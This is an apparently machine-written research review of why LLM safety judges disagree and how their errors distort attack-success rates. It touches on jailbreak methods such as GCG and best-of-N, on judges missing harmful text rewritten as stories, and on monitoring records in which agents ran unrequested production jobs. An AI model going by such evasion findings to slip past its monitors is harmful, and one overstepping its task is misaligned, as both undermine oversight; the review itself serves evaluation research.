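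The three language-model judges in PandaGuard had identical instructions, yet GPT-4o was stricter than the other two, particularly on expert advice and government decision-making. The judges agreed more on sexual content and harassment than on malware and economic harm. Shen and colleagues suggest that safety guidelines may be clearer for some harms than others, and that judges draw the line between dangerous information and legitimate education in different places. An explanation of how a computer virus spreads, for example, could be classed as either.

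A judge can also flag fewer responses than other judges for some types of harm and more for others. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer using retrieved documents, compared three trained classifiers. Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, but ShieldGemma's kappas with them were only 0.47 and 0.48. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime, and more about chemical weapons, radiological weapons and explosives.

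### Differences in severity

Sometimes the same judge is the stricter one in nearly all disagreements. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 apply the same rubric to 3,534 answers to medical questions. The judges assessed whether each answer was unsafely overconfident, meaning it gave a definite diagnosis or treatment without enough information.

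GPT-5.4-nano and Sonnet agreed on 67% of answers, with a kappa of 0.19. GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147 answers, and Sonnet alone flagged 15. These figures imply that GPT-5.4-nano flagged roughly 39% of all the answers and Sonnet roughly 7%. In the Rasch model, the numbers of answers flagged by only one judge imply a difference in severity of about 4.3. If Sonnet had a 50% chance of flagging an answer, GPT-5.4-nano would have about a 99% chance of flagging it.

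The gap varied by target model. GPT-5.4-nano's flagging rate was 54 percentage points above Sonnet's on answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 5 points above on answers from Grok 4.3. Even GPT-5.4-nano, the stricter judge, rarely flagged Grok's answers as overconfident, so the two rates could not differ by much.

Two judges cannot have a high kappa if one flags far more responses than the other. On Jeon and colleagues' held-out responses, Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.5%, while StrongREJECT and the Claude judge each flagged 25.1%. Even if the Claude judge had flagged every response that Llama Guard 4 did, the kappa between those two could not have exceeded 0.20. Flagging rates also differed on the main dataset (Cochran's Q = 295,589), though a significant result was almost certain with over half a million responses.

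Safety judges can differ in which responses they flag as well as in how many. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven trained classifiers on about 35,500 Chinese responses to disguised harmful requests. Of the responses labelled safe in the reference data, WildGuard flagged 3% and PolyGuard flagged 69%. But PolyGuard flagged only 43% of the unsafe responses, a smaller share than of the safe ones. Making PolyGuard flag less often would not by itself bring its verdicts into line with WildGuard's.

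Yang and colleagues also show how a tester can make a judge stricter or more lenient without changing the judge itself. Qwen3Guard has a middle label for disputed cases. Counting that label as unsafe instead of safe raised the share of safe responses it flagged from 7% to 15%.

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked at scores instead of verdicts. Apollo gave 16 models 2,904 records of AI agents doing programming work. Each record contained a planted failure, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. The models knew which type of failure to look for and rated its seriousness from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores and Claude models low ones.

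Two records show how far apart the scores could be. In one, an agent was supposed to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data and cost money. In the other, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file after correctly noting that such tokens are public by design.

| Judge | Unrequested production run | Public token in a file |
|---|---|---|
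| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a cutoff of 7, three of these models would flag the production run, and only GPT-5.5 would flag the token. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the production run the same score but were six points apart on the token, so no single correction for severity could make their scores match on both records.

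Despite these gaps, the models often ranked the records similarly. Rank correlations among the Claude Sonnet and Opus models were between 0.88 and 0.93. A rank correlation doesn't reflect how harshly a model scores, because adding two points to every score leaves the order unchanged. Two models that rank records almost identically can therefore still send very different numbers of them for human review. The testers had also deliberately varied the seriousness of the failures they planted, and a wide range makes records easier to rank.

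Apollo Research found that, for most models, averaging repeated scores from the same model barely brought them closer to the reference scores, while averaging scores from different models helped more. Averaging repeated scores reduces random variation, so most of the error must have been consistent. The reference scores came from a pipeline of language models, which limits any claim about which judge was right, but comparisons between the judges' scores don't depend on the reference scores.

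### Why the coefficients cannot be averaged

Agreement can also be high. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests models that can call software tools, three judges from different providers sorted 607 responses into four kinds of behaviour, such as complying or redirecting the user. They were unanimous on 91% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.78. Averaging this kappa with Jeon and colleagues' 0.23 would give about 0.5, which isn't typical of either set of judges.

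The studies' agreement figures are hard to combine. Harm was more common in some datasets than in others, which can change an agreement coefficient by itself (the prevalence effect). The tasks also differ, since some judges assigned one of four behaviours while others decided whether financial advice was safe. The studies use different coefficients too, and a rank correlation of 0.9 between scores can't be converted to a kappa value. Weighting by size wouldn't help, because Jeon and colleagues' dataset would dominate the result. Its 563,000 responses are also far from independent, since they come from only about 10,000 prompts.

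Studies are more consistent about the general patterns than about the exact figures. Judges usually agree more about details that can be checked in the text, such as a missing referral, than about whether a response is safe overall. Much of the disagreement is also systematic. Some judges are stricter than others, either in general or on particular subjects, and rerunning them wouldn't remove the difference.

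Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is mistaken. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two judges may disagree because they define a successful attack differently, or because they share a definition but make different errors in applying it. A low kappa doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

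## Why judges disagree

Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses and identified what caused two of the largest gaps between them. They used 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset to attack two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack, GCG, adds an optimised string of characters to each request. One researcher labelled every response as a success or a failure without seeing the judges' verdicts.

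In the table, "missed" counts responses that the annotator called successful attacks but the judge passed. "Extra" counts responses that the judge flagged but the annotator did not.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Missed | Extra | Kappa with annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
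| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, written criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

All eight judges passed 918 of the responses and all eight flagged another 10, so they were unanimous on 89%. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses the annotator marked as successes.

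Judges can produce similar success rates but reach different verdicts on individual responses. GPT-4o, given a scale but no criteria, flagged 48 responses, as many as the annotator did, but the annotator had flagged only 32 of those.

### Opposite conclusions about two models

The annotator's labels show little difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3, and six of the eight judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation service gave the opposite result, also by more than a factor of two. Only the moderation service's difference was statistically significant after Wan and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons, but a researcher who used only one of these two judges could easily have reported its result.

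The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 responses that the annotator marked as successes. Fourteen of the 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. If the classifier had flagged those 14, it would have measured a 4.6% attack success rate for Llama-3, almost the same as the rate it measured for Llama-2.

The moderation service flagged 40 of Llama-3's responses, including 34 that the annotator did not count as successes. The phrase matcher identified 32 of those 34 as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Without those 32 refusals, the service's success rate for Llama-3 would have been 1.5% instead of 7.7%.

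The moderation service's flags on refusals are clearly errors if the aim is to count successful attacks, but they may be correct by the service's own standard, since it checks for violent content and receives only the response. The HarmBench classifier's misses are harder to interpret. It checks for an unambiguous instance of what the user requested, while the annotator asked whether a fake story could plausibly cause harm. The classifier may have applied a stricter criterion to weak pieces of fake news, or it may have made mistakes.

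These explanations depend partly on the labels of one annotator, the study's first author, who wrote the criterion after a pilot and applied it alone. For serious requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a response counted as a success if it complied and gave steps, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, the response had to be plausibly harmful. Another annotator might draw these lines elsewhere, particularly for misinformation. Wan and colleagues also admit that an annotator may not recognize a false claim about an unfamiliar country. The finding about refusals is firmer because the phrase matcher identified them independently.

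Larger differences between attacks appeared with every judge. Wan and colleagues also tested refusal-direction ablation, an attack that suppresses the internal signal a model uses to refuse. Every judge gave it a success rate at least 58 points higher than GCG's.

### Criteria that researchers inherit

Few researchers choose the criterion their judge applies. Of the 76 papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judging model, and 23 gave none. A few papers combined approaches. In most of these papers, then, the criterion came with a dataset, classifier or prompt that someone else had built.

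An inherited criterion can be badly wrong for the task. Wan and colleagues also tried ToxiGuardrail, a classifier that detects toxic language, but left it out of the main comparison. It flagged three of the 1,040 responses, and none of the three came from a successful attack. Most of the successful attacks produced harmful instructions in polite language.

The datasets that developers use to train and test judges also follow different policies. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how this affects a single classifier's scores. Qwen3Guard has a middle label for disputed cases, which users can count as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). On requests from the Aegis dataset, the largest version had an F1 score of 91.4 with the strict setting and 76.0 with the loose one. On requests from OpenAI's moderation dataset, the scores were 68.8 and 81.3. Neither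 setting is more accurate in general, because the two datasets treat borderline requests differently.

The choice between the two settings mattered much less for responses. On six of seven English response datasets, their F1 scores were within two points of each other. Qwen Team suggests that some developers allow a borderline request because they expect the model to answer it safely, while others prefer to block it at the start. That difference matters less once there is a response to read.

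Different criteria are also the most likely reason that two of Jeon and colleagues' judges had a kappa of only 0.033, even though they ran on the same model.

### Whether judges follow a changed policy

A researcher who doesn't want an inherited criterion can write a new one into the judge's instructions, but this only helps if the judge follows it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including three trained safety classifiers, with several policies.

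The base policy covered five subjects, such as self-harm and sexual content, and treated neutral information about most of them as safe. One altered policy made everything about self-harm safe and everything about sex unsafe. Another made any mention of the five subjects unsafe, including a request for self-harm resources. The altered policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but the judges changed about 5% on average.

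Removing the policy had almost no effect on how well the judges matched the base policy's labels. The judges were probably applying a boundary learned in training that happened to resemble the base policy. A test of agreement with human labels would not have revealed this, because a judge that ignored its instructions would have scored as well as one that followed them.

Two further experiments help rule out a general failure to follow instructions. Alloula and colleagues told the judges that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, and most judges applied this absurd rule with over 95% accuracy to texts about sport and other harmless subjects. They also presented the two altered policies as a sorting task, with the labels "1" and "2" and no mention of safety. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts, but still fewer than they should have.

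However, hiding the purpose of the task does not reliably help. When the judges assessed responses in the four languages under the stricter policy, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two classes) was 68.4% with safety labels and 49.4% with the neutral labels, no better than guessing.

The evidence is also stronger for requests than for responses. On requests, balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% under the base policy to 57.5% and 54.1% under the altered ones. On responses, it fell less, from 72.6% to 68.9% and 68.4%.

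In another experiment, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*) gave five models records of what AI agents had done and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. The models judged the records first under a strict policy, then under a lenient one that covered the same risks. Each judge changed between 32% and 71% of its verdicts. All but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe.

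The kind of change may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous records, which a judge could reasonably decide either way. Alloula and colleagues' policies required verdicts that few developers would want, such as treating a request for self-harm resources as unsafe. A judge may follow its instructions on borderline cases but fall back on its training when the instructions contradict that training. Weng and colleagues' flip rates also show only that verdicts changed in the right direction, not whether the right verdicts changed.

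### Rewording the same criterion

Verdicts can also change when only the wording of the criterion changes. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of one judging prompt. All of them defined a harmful response as one that gives specific, actionable information enabling the harmful behaviour. Each version told the judge to assess either each claim separately or the response as a whole, and did so with or without an expert persona. Zhang wrote three phrasings for each of these four combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used all 12 prompts to judge six target models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests.

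The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that Sonnet judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on Sonnet's system prompt, a swing of 24.2 percentage points. Changing the phrasing while keeping the structure and persona fixed produced swings of up to 20.1 points. For example, Sonnet judged 21.1% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful with the prompt "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level." The average swing across the six target models was 13.4 points, and the swing for GPT-4.1 was only 2.1.

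Most of this variation comes from copyright requests, for which the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. The rate varied by at most 5.4 points in every other category, and not at all for harassment. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so its swing could move the overall harmful rate by about 10 points. The average rate for the six models moved by about 12 points. The category figures imply that the average on the other 300 requests moved by at most about 3.5 points.

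Zhang suggests that copyright cases are open to interpretation, as when a model paraphrases a protected text. The definition may also contribute to the disagreement. HarmBench's copyright requests ask for text such as song lyrics and book passages, and a song lyric is not "actionable information" in any ordinary sense. It was therefore unclear whether the definition applied, and small changes in phrasing may have changed the judge's verdict. If so, the largest effect in the study comes from a gap in the definition, and the experiment is weaker evidence that judges are inconsistent when the definition clearly applies.

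The rewordings had less effect on the ranking of the target models. Zhang compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, and two prompts disagreed on average about the order of fewer than one pair. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts.

The order of models with similar rates was less stable. Zhang repeatedly drew new samples from the 400 requests and checked whether all 12 prompts put two models in the same order. The prompts produced different orders for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 83.6% of the samples. GLM-5 usually looked worse when the judge assessed separate claims, but the two were nearly level when it assessed whole responses. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

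The effect of a prompt's wording can also be mistaken for a difference between judging models. In a second experiment, Zhang divided the prompts among three models, and GLM-5 ran only the third phrasing of each prompt. Its average harmful rate was 14.2%, against 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2, which made GLM-5 seem the strictest. Sonnet averaged about 17% on those same four prompts in the main experiment.

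Weng and colleagues checked more carefully that their rewordings were equivalent. Three people had to agree that each pair of policies matched on six points, including scope, exceptions and burden of proof. The researchers also reran each judge on identical instructions and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed anyway. After this correction, rewording changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts for four smaller models and none for the larger GPT-5.6-sol. Altering a policy's sentence structure, for example by switching between active and passive voice, had the largest single effect, changing 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts. Moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts.

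In Weng and colleagues' tests, changing from a strict to a lenient policy altered at least 32% of every judge's verdicts, about three times the largest effect of a rewording that kept the same meaning. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". Alloula and colleagues found that three neutral rewordings barely affected most judges' accuracy, although a judge can keep the same accuracy while changing which items it gets wrong.

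### Cutoffs and missing information

Judges that return scores can disagree because their users choose different cutoffs. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests safety classifiers on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that F1 scores for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a cutoff of about 0.1, rather than the usual 0.5. Results for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model instructed to act as a judge, hardly changed across cutoffs, and it tended to flag too much at all of them.

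A score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for every judge, so giving two judges the same cutoff doesn't make them equally strict. The choice of cutoff can also greatly affect accuracy. When Wan and colleagues counted only the top score on GPT-4o's 1-to-5 scale as a success, instead of 3 and above, the model's kappa with the annotator fell from 0.65 to 0.31. This cause is easy to investigate, because a researcher who has kept the scores can try other cutoffs without running the judge again.

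Differences in what the judges receive are harder to fix afterwards. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's moderation service and the GPT-4o judge whose prompt had a scale but no criteria both saw the response without the request, so they could not check whether the response did what the user had asked.

Two judges could also disagree about a new slang word because only one of them was trained on text containing it. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, close to the end of many judges' training data. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. Similar explanations of regional terms in the other four languages gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges could already interpret the terms.

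Extra information can also distort a verdict. Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Random variation between runs probably explains some of these changes, but not why so many went in the same direction.

### Apologies, stories and repeated runs

A response's style can affect how safe it looks to a judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 language models pairs of responses and asked which was safer, or whether they were equally safe. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. The harmful content still followed, so the right answer was a tie.

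Most of the judges preferred the apologetic version. For GPT-4 Turbo, that version's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus almost always correctly rated the two versions a tie. An apology could make two judges disagree about responses with the same harmful content.

The 97-point figure exaggerates the practical effect, because the apology was the only difference between the two texts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran a more realistic test, comparing responses from different models and adding the apology to all of one model's responses. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. The order of the two responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points, and longer phrasing had almost none. A panel of three judges with partly opposing biases reduced these effects but did not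 remove them. The judges all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

Judges that assess one response at a time are also sensitive to style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in several styles. When the responses were rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones, up from 6. ShieldGemma missed 35, up from 25, and WildGuard missed 6, up from 1. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer but flagged three more safe responses. People who labelled the stories without seeing the original labels reached the same judgments, so the rewriting had apparently not made the content safer. The sample is small, and the changes for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 involve only a few responses.

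One of these results is relevant to the dispute over Llama-2 and Llama-3. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote the responses in the style of a news report, the HarmBench classifier missed 12 harmful responses instead of 6, while the other three judges' results hardly changed. The classifier may therefore have missed fake news in Wan and colleagues' experiment partly because of the news style, and not only because of a stricter view of what counts as misinformation.

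Judges also make random errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B changed between 3.1% and 5.7% of their judgments on a second run, even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. Weng and colleagues found rates from 0.7% to 6.8% with newer models. These changes can matter when harm is rare. If a judge flags 5% of responses, changing 5% of its verdicts could replace many of its flags. But these rates are too low to explain cases where two judges disagree on a third of the outputs.

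### Different purposes or measurement error

Some disagreement is legitimate because judges for different products should flag different things. Making them agree would make at least one of them worse. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 applied a coherent standard in objecting to language models giving regulated advice, even though other judges didn't share it. The two settings of Qwen3Guard suited different datasets. Weng and colleagues' judges changed many verdicts when the policy became more lenient, as they should have.

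Other disagreements come from measurement errors under almost any criterion. A judge may pass harmful instructions because they are written as a story, treat a harmful text as safer because it opens with an apology, count a refusal as a successful attack, or change its verdict when an exception moves to another part of the policy.

The argument from purpose also has a weakness, because it assumes that whoever uses the judge has chosen its criterion. Wan and colleagues' review suggests that this is uncommon. OpenAI may have good reasons to leave misinformation out of its moderation categories, but 23 of the service's 35 misses in Wan and colleagues' experiment were responses to misinformation requests. A researcher who meant to count those would get the wrong answer. Given Alloula and colleagues' results, even a researcher who writes a careful policy may still get verdicts based on the judge's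 training.

Differences in criteria probably explain more of the disagreement between judges of different kinds than wording or random variation does. Weng and colleagues tested changes of policy and changes of wording on the same judges, and the policy changes had a much larger effect. Even the large swings Zhang reported came mostly from a category that the shared definition barely covered. Error matters more when judges are supposed to share a criterion, and when many of the responses involve a style or subject that one judge handles badly.

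No experiment has yet measured how much of the disagreement among widely used judges comes from errors in applying their criteria and how much comes from differences between the criteria. A good test would be to have several people label each of Wan and colleagues' 112 disputed responses under each judge's own stated criterion, which would show whether the judge had applied it correctly. If judges disagreed even though each had applied its own criterion correctly, the disagreement would be about what to count as harm. Researchers can correct a success rate for a judge's known error rates, but they have to choose between criteria themselves.

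## When judges agree and are wrong

Judges that agree on an output may all be wrong, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, three judges that each misjudge 10% of outputs would all be wrong on only 0.1% of them, and a unanimous verdict would almost certainly be correct.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same developer shared more wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. A tester who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

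Safety verdicts have only two options, so two judges that are both wrong about an output always agree. Judges might be wrong about the same outputs because they have similar training or similar habits. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, a 2026 paper on using several models to label data, notes that language models share training text, synthetic data and alignment procedures. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between general language models and a different kind of judge, and suggests overly literal reading and a reluctance to give top grades as possible causes.

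### Unanimous mistakes about attacked models

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on the outputs of models under attack. They used five attack methods to put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The methods ranged from simply asking to best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

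Schwinn and colleagues tested the four judges (the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard and JailJudge) on 2,746 of the outputs, half of them harmful and half harmless for each combination of attack and target model. The judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. For example, when the attacker made the request directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

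Different cutoffs would not have helped much. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

To see whether agreement predicted accuracy, Schwinn and colleagues defined a concordance score. If $p$ is the share of judges that flag an output, the score is one minus the binary entropy of $p$:

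$$S = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p)$$

The agreement score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for an even split. Schwinn and colleagues averaged the score over the outputs for each of the 100 requests and found no reliable relationship between that average and accuracy. For several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

In another test, Schwinn and colleagues set aside one of the four judges at a time and measured its accuracy on the outputs that the other three had all misjudged. Three of the judges, whose overall accuracy was between 51% and 59%, were right on only 17% to 30% of these outputs. The researchers conclude that outputs that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for the others.

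A simpler explanation is that the judges share a tendency to flag too much, which could produce the whole drop even if no particular output was unusually hard. Suppose every judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 80% of harmless ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. Each judge would be right on 55% of a balanced set. If three of them are all wrong about an output, it is almost certainly harmless, because they rarely miss harmful ones. The fourth judge would then be right only 20% of the time. Repeating the test separately for harmful and harmless outputs would help separate the two explanations.

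Schwinn and colleagues also released two datasets. One, ReliableBench, contains the 41 requests that the judges labeled most accurately, with an average accuracy of 70%. Schwinn and colleagues describe these as requests on which judges agree, but they selected them by accuracy. Choosing the requests with the highest accuracy guarantees a higher average on the same labels, so a new judge's accuracy may not rise as much on these requests. Like filtering for agreement, this selection also removes the cases that judges handle worst.

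JudgeStressTest, a dataset for testing new judges, contains 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges got right. A developer should report accuracy on its harmful and harmless outputs separately, because if most of them are harmless outputs that the original judges wrongly flagged, a new judge could score well by flagging very little.

### What the coin-flip result covers

The claim that judges are barely better than a coin flip applies to an unusual set of outputs. Before labelling the outputs, Schwinn and colleagues ran a trained version of StrongREJECT on all of them and kept only those it flagged. This saved a lot of work, since most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal, but it also removed most of the easy cases. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs and StrongREJECT flags 500. A second judge that is right on 55% of those 500 and 99% of the rest would be right on about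 97% overall.

StrongREJECT was often wrong. Of the 6,642 outputs it flagged, people rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the two percentages and gives the harmful share as 78%, but it also reports that higher harm ratings were rarer, which fits 22%. Best-of-N probably contributed to the false flags, because they accumulate over thousands of attempts.

Different criteria can't easily explain these false flags. The labellers counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. StrongREJECT is supposed to be stricter, since it requires a specific and convincing answer. But some of the other judges' misses may reflect stricter criteria.

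The study therefore supports the narrower claim that these four judges are poor at telling real successes from false alarms once one judge has flagged an attacked model's output. That is still a serious problem, because the flagged outputs determine the attack success rate.

Schwinn and colleagues correct success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In one comparison, this moved best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. Multiplying by precision removes false flags but does not add back the harmful outputs the judge missed. Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, so the study can't show how many of them were harmful.

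### How a judge's errors change a score

Correcting for both kinds of error requires two rates. Sensitivity ($Se$) is the share of harmful outputs that a judge flags, and specificity ($Sp$) is the share of safe outputs that it passes. If the true harmful rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report a rate of

$$p = \theta \, Se + (1 - \theta)(1 - Sp)$$

The table shows two invented judges that each assess 10,000 outputs, of which 600 (6%) are harmful.

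| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 540 | 420 |
| Safe outputs flagged | 470 | 94 |
| Reported harmful rate | 10.1% | 5.1% |

Judge A catches more of the harmful outputs, but its reported rate of harm is far too high because a 5% error rate on 9,400 safe outputs produces 470 false flags. Judge B's reported rate is closer to the truth, partly because the 94 safe outputs it wrongly flags offset some of the 180 harmful outputs it misses.

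In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It rearranges the equation above:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This gives 0.051 / 0.85, or 6%, for Judge A and 0.0414 / 0.69, also 6%, for Judge B. The correction recovers the overall rate but can't identify which of Judge A's 1,010 flags are wrong.

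Researchers usually estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of outputs labeled by humans. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain mistakes, the estimates measure how well the judge agrees with the annotator rather than how often it is right.

### When the correction fails

The denominator of the correction, $Se + Sp - 1$, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to harm. Dividing by a weak judge's small $J$ magnifies any error in the numerator.

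Small errors in estimating specificity matter even for a good judge. If a researcher estimated Judge A's specificity as 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 4.9% instead of 6%. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,800 labelled safe outputs.

A more serious problem is applying error rates measured on one target model's outputs to another's. Suppose two target models both have a true harmful rate of 6%. Judge A has its usual error rates on the first model's outputs, but its specificity is only 0.90 on the second's, perhaps because the second model discusses the harm at length when it refuses. The judge flags 10.1% of the first model's outputs and 14.8% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first model's error rates gives 6% and 11.5%, which widens the false gap from 4.7 points to 5.5.

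This happens because, with shared error rates, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by $J$. If the raw gap has the wrong sign, the correction makes the error larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case in real data. The judge, Mistral Large, assessed whether answers to biology questions were correct, not whether they were safe. Its $J$ was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy.

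| Method | Estimated lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The last method, PPI++, starts with the average human label on a sample of each model's outputs and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on further outputs. If the judge is poor, PPI++ gives its verdicts little weight and relies mostly on the human labels. Here, PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead.

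Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each target model and checking whether the values differ. Finding no significant difference does not guarantee that the models can safely share a correction. On mathematics questions, the difference in $J$ was not statistically significant and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Even a judge that is equally accurate on both models' outputs can report different attack success rates when the true rates are the same. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two target models each have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first model's outputs, and 0.90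 and 0.70 on the second's. The paper also cites a real case in which two judges often classified a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark shows that error rates measured on one set of responses can transfer badly to another. When Maple and colleagues tested the benchmark's judges against human labels, the judges missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, the benchmark should report at least 37.9% of responses as harmful, even for a model that produced none. It reported 18.65% under attack, and the Rogan-Gladen correction, which adjusts for judge error, turns that into an impossible −42%.

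A harmful rate can't be negative, so the measured error rates can't apply to the benchmark's own responses. The calibration set had 859 responses to attacks built from only 15 requests, while the benchmark used 264 requests and a different set of target models. The calibration responses may have been harder to judge. Maple and colleagues say that the benchmark's absolute rates are not precise, but argue that comparing every model with the same reference system cancels part of the error. That would work only to the extent that the judges make similar errors on each model's responses.

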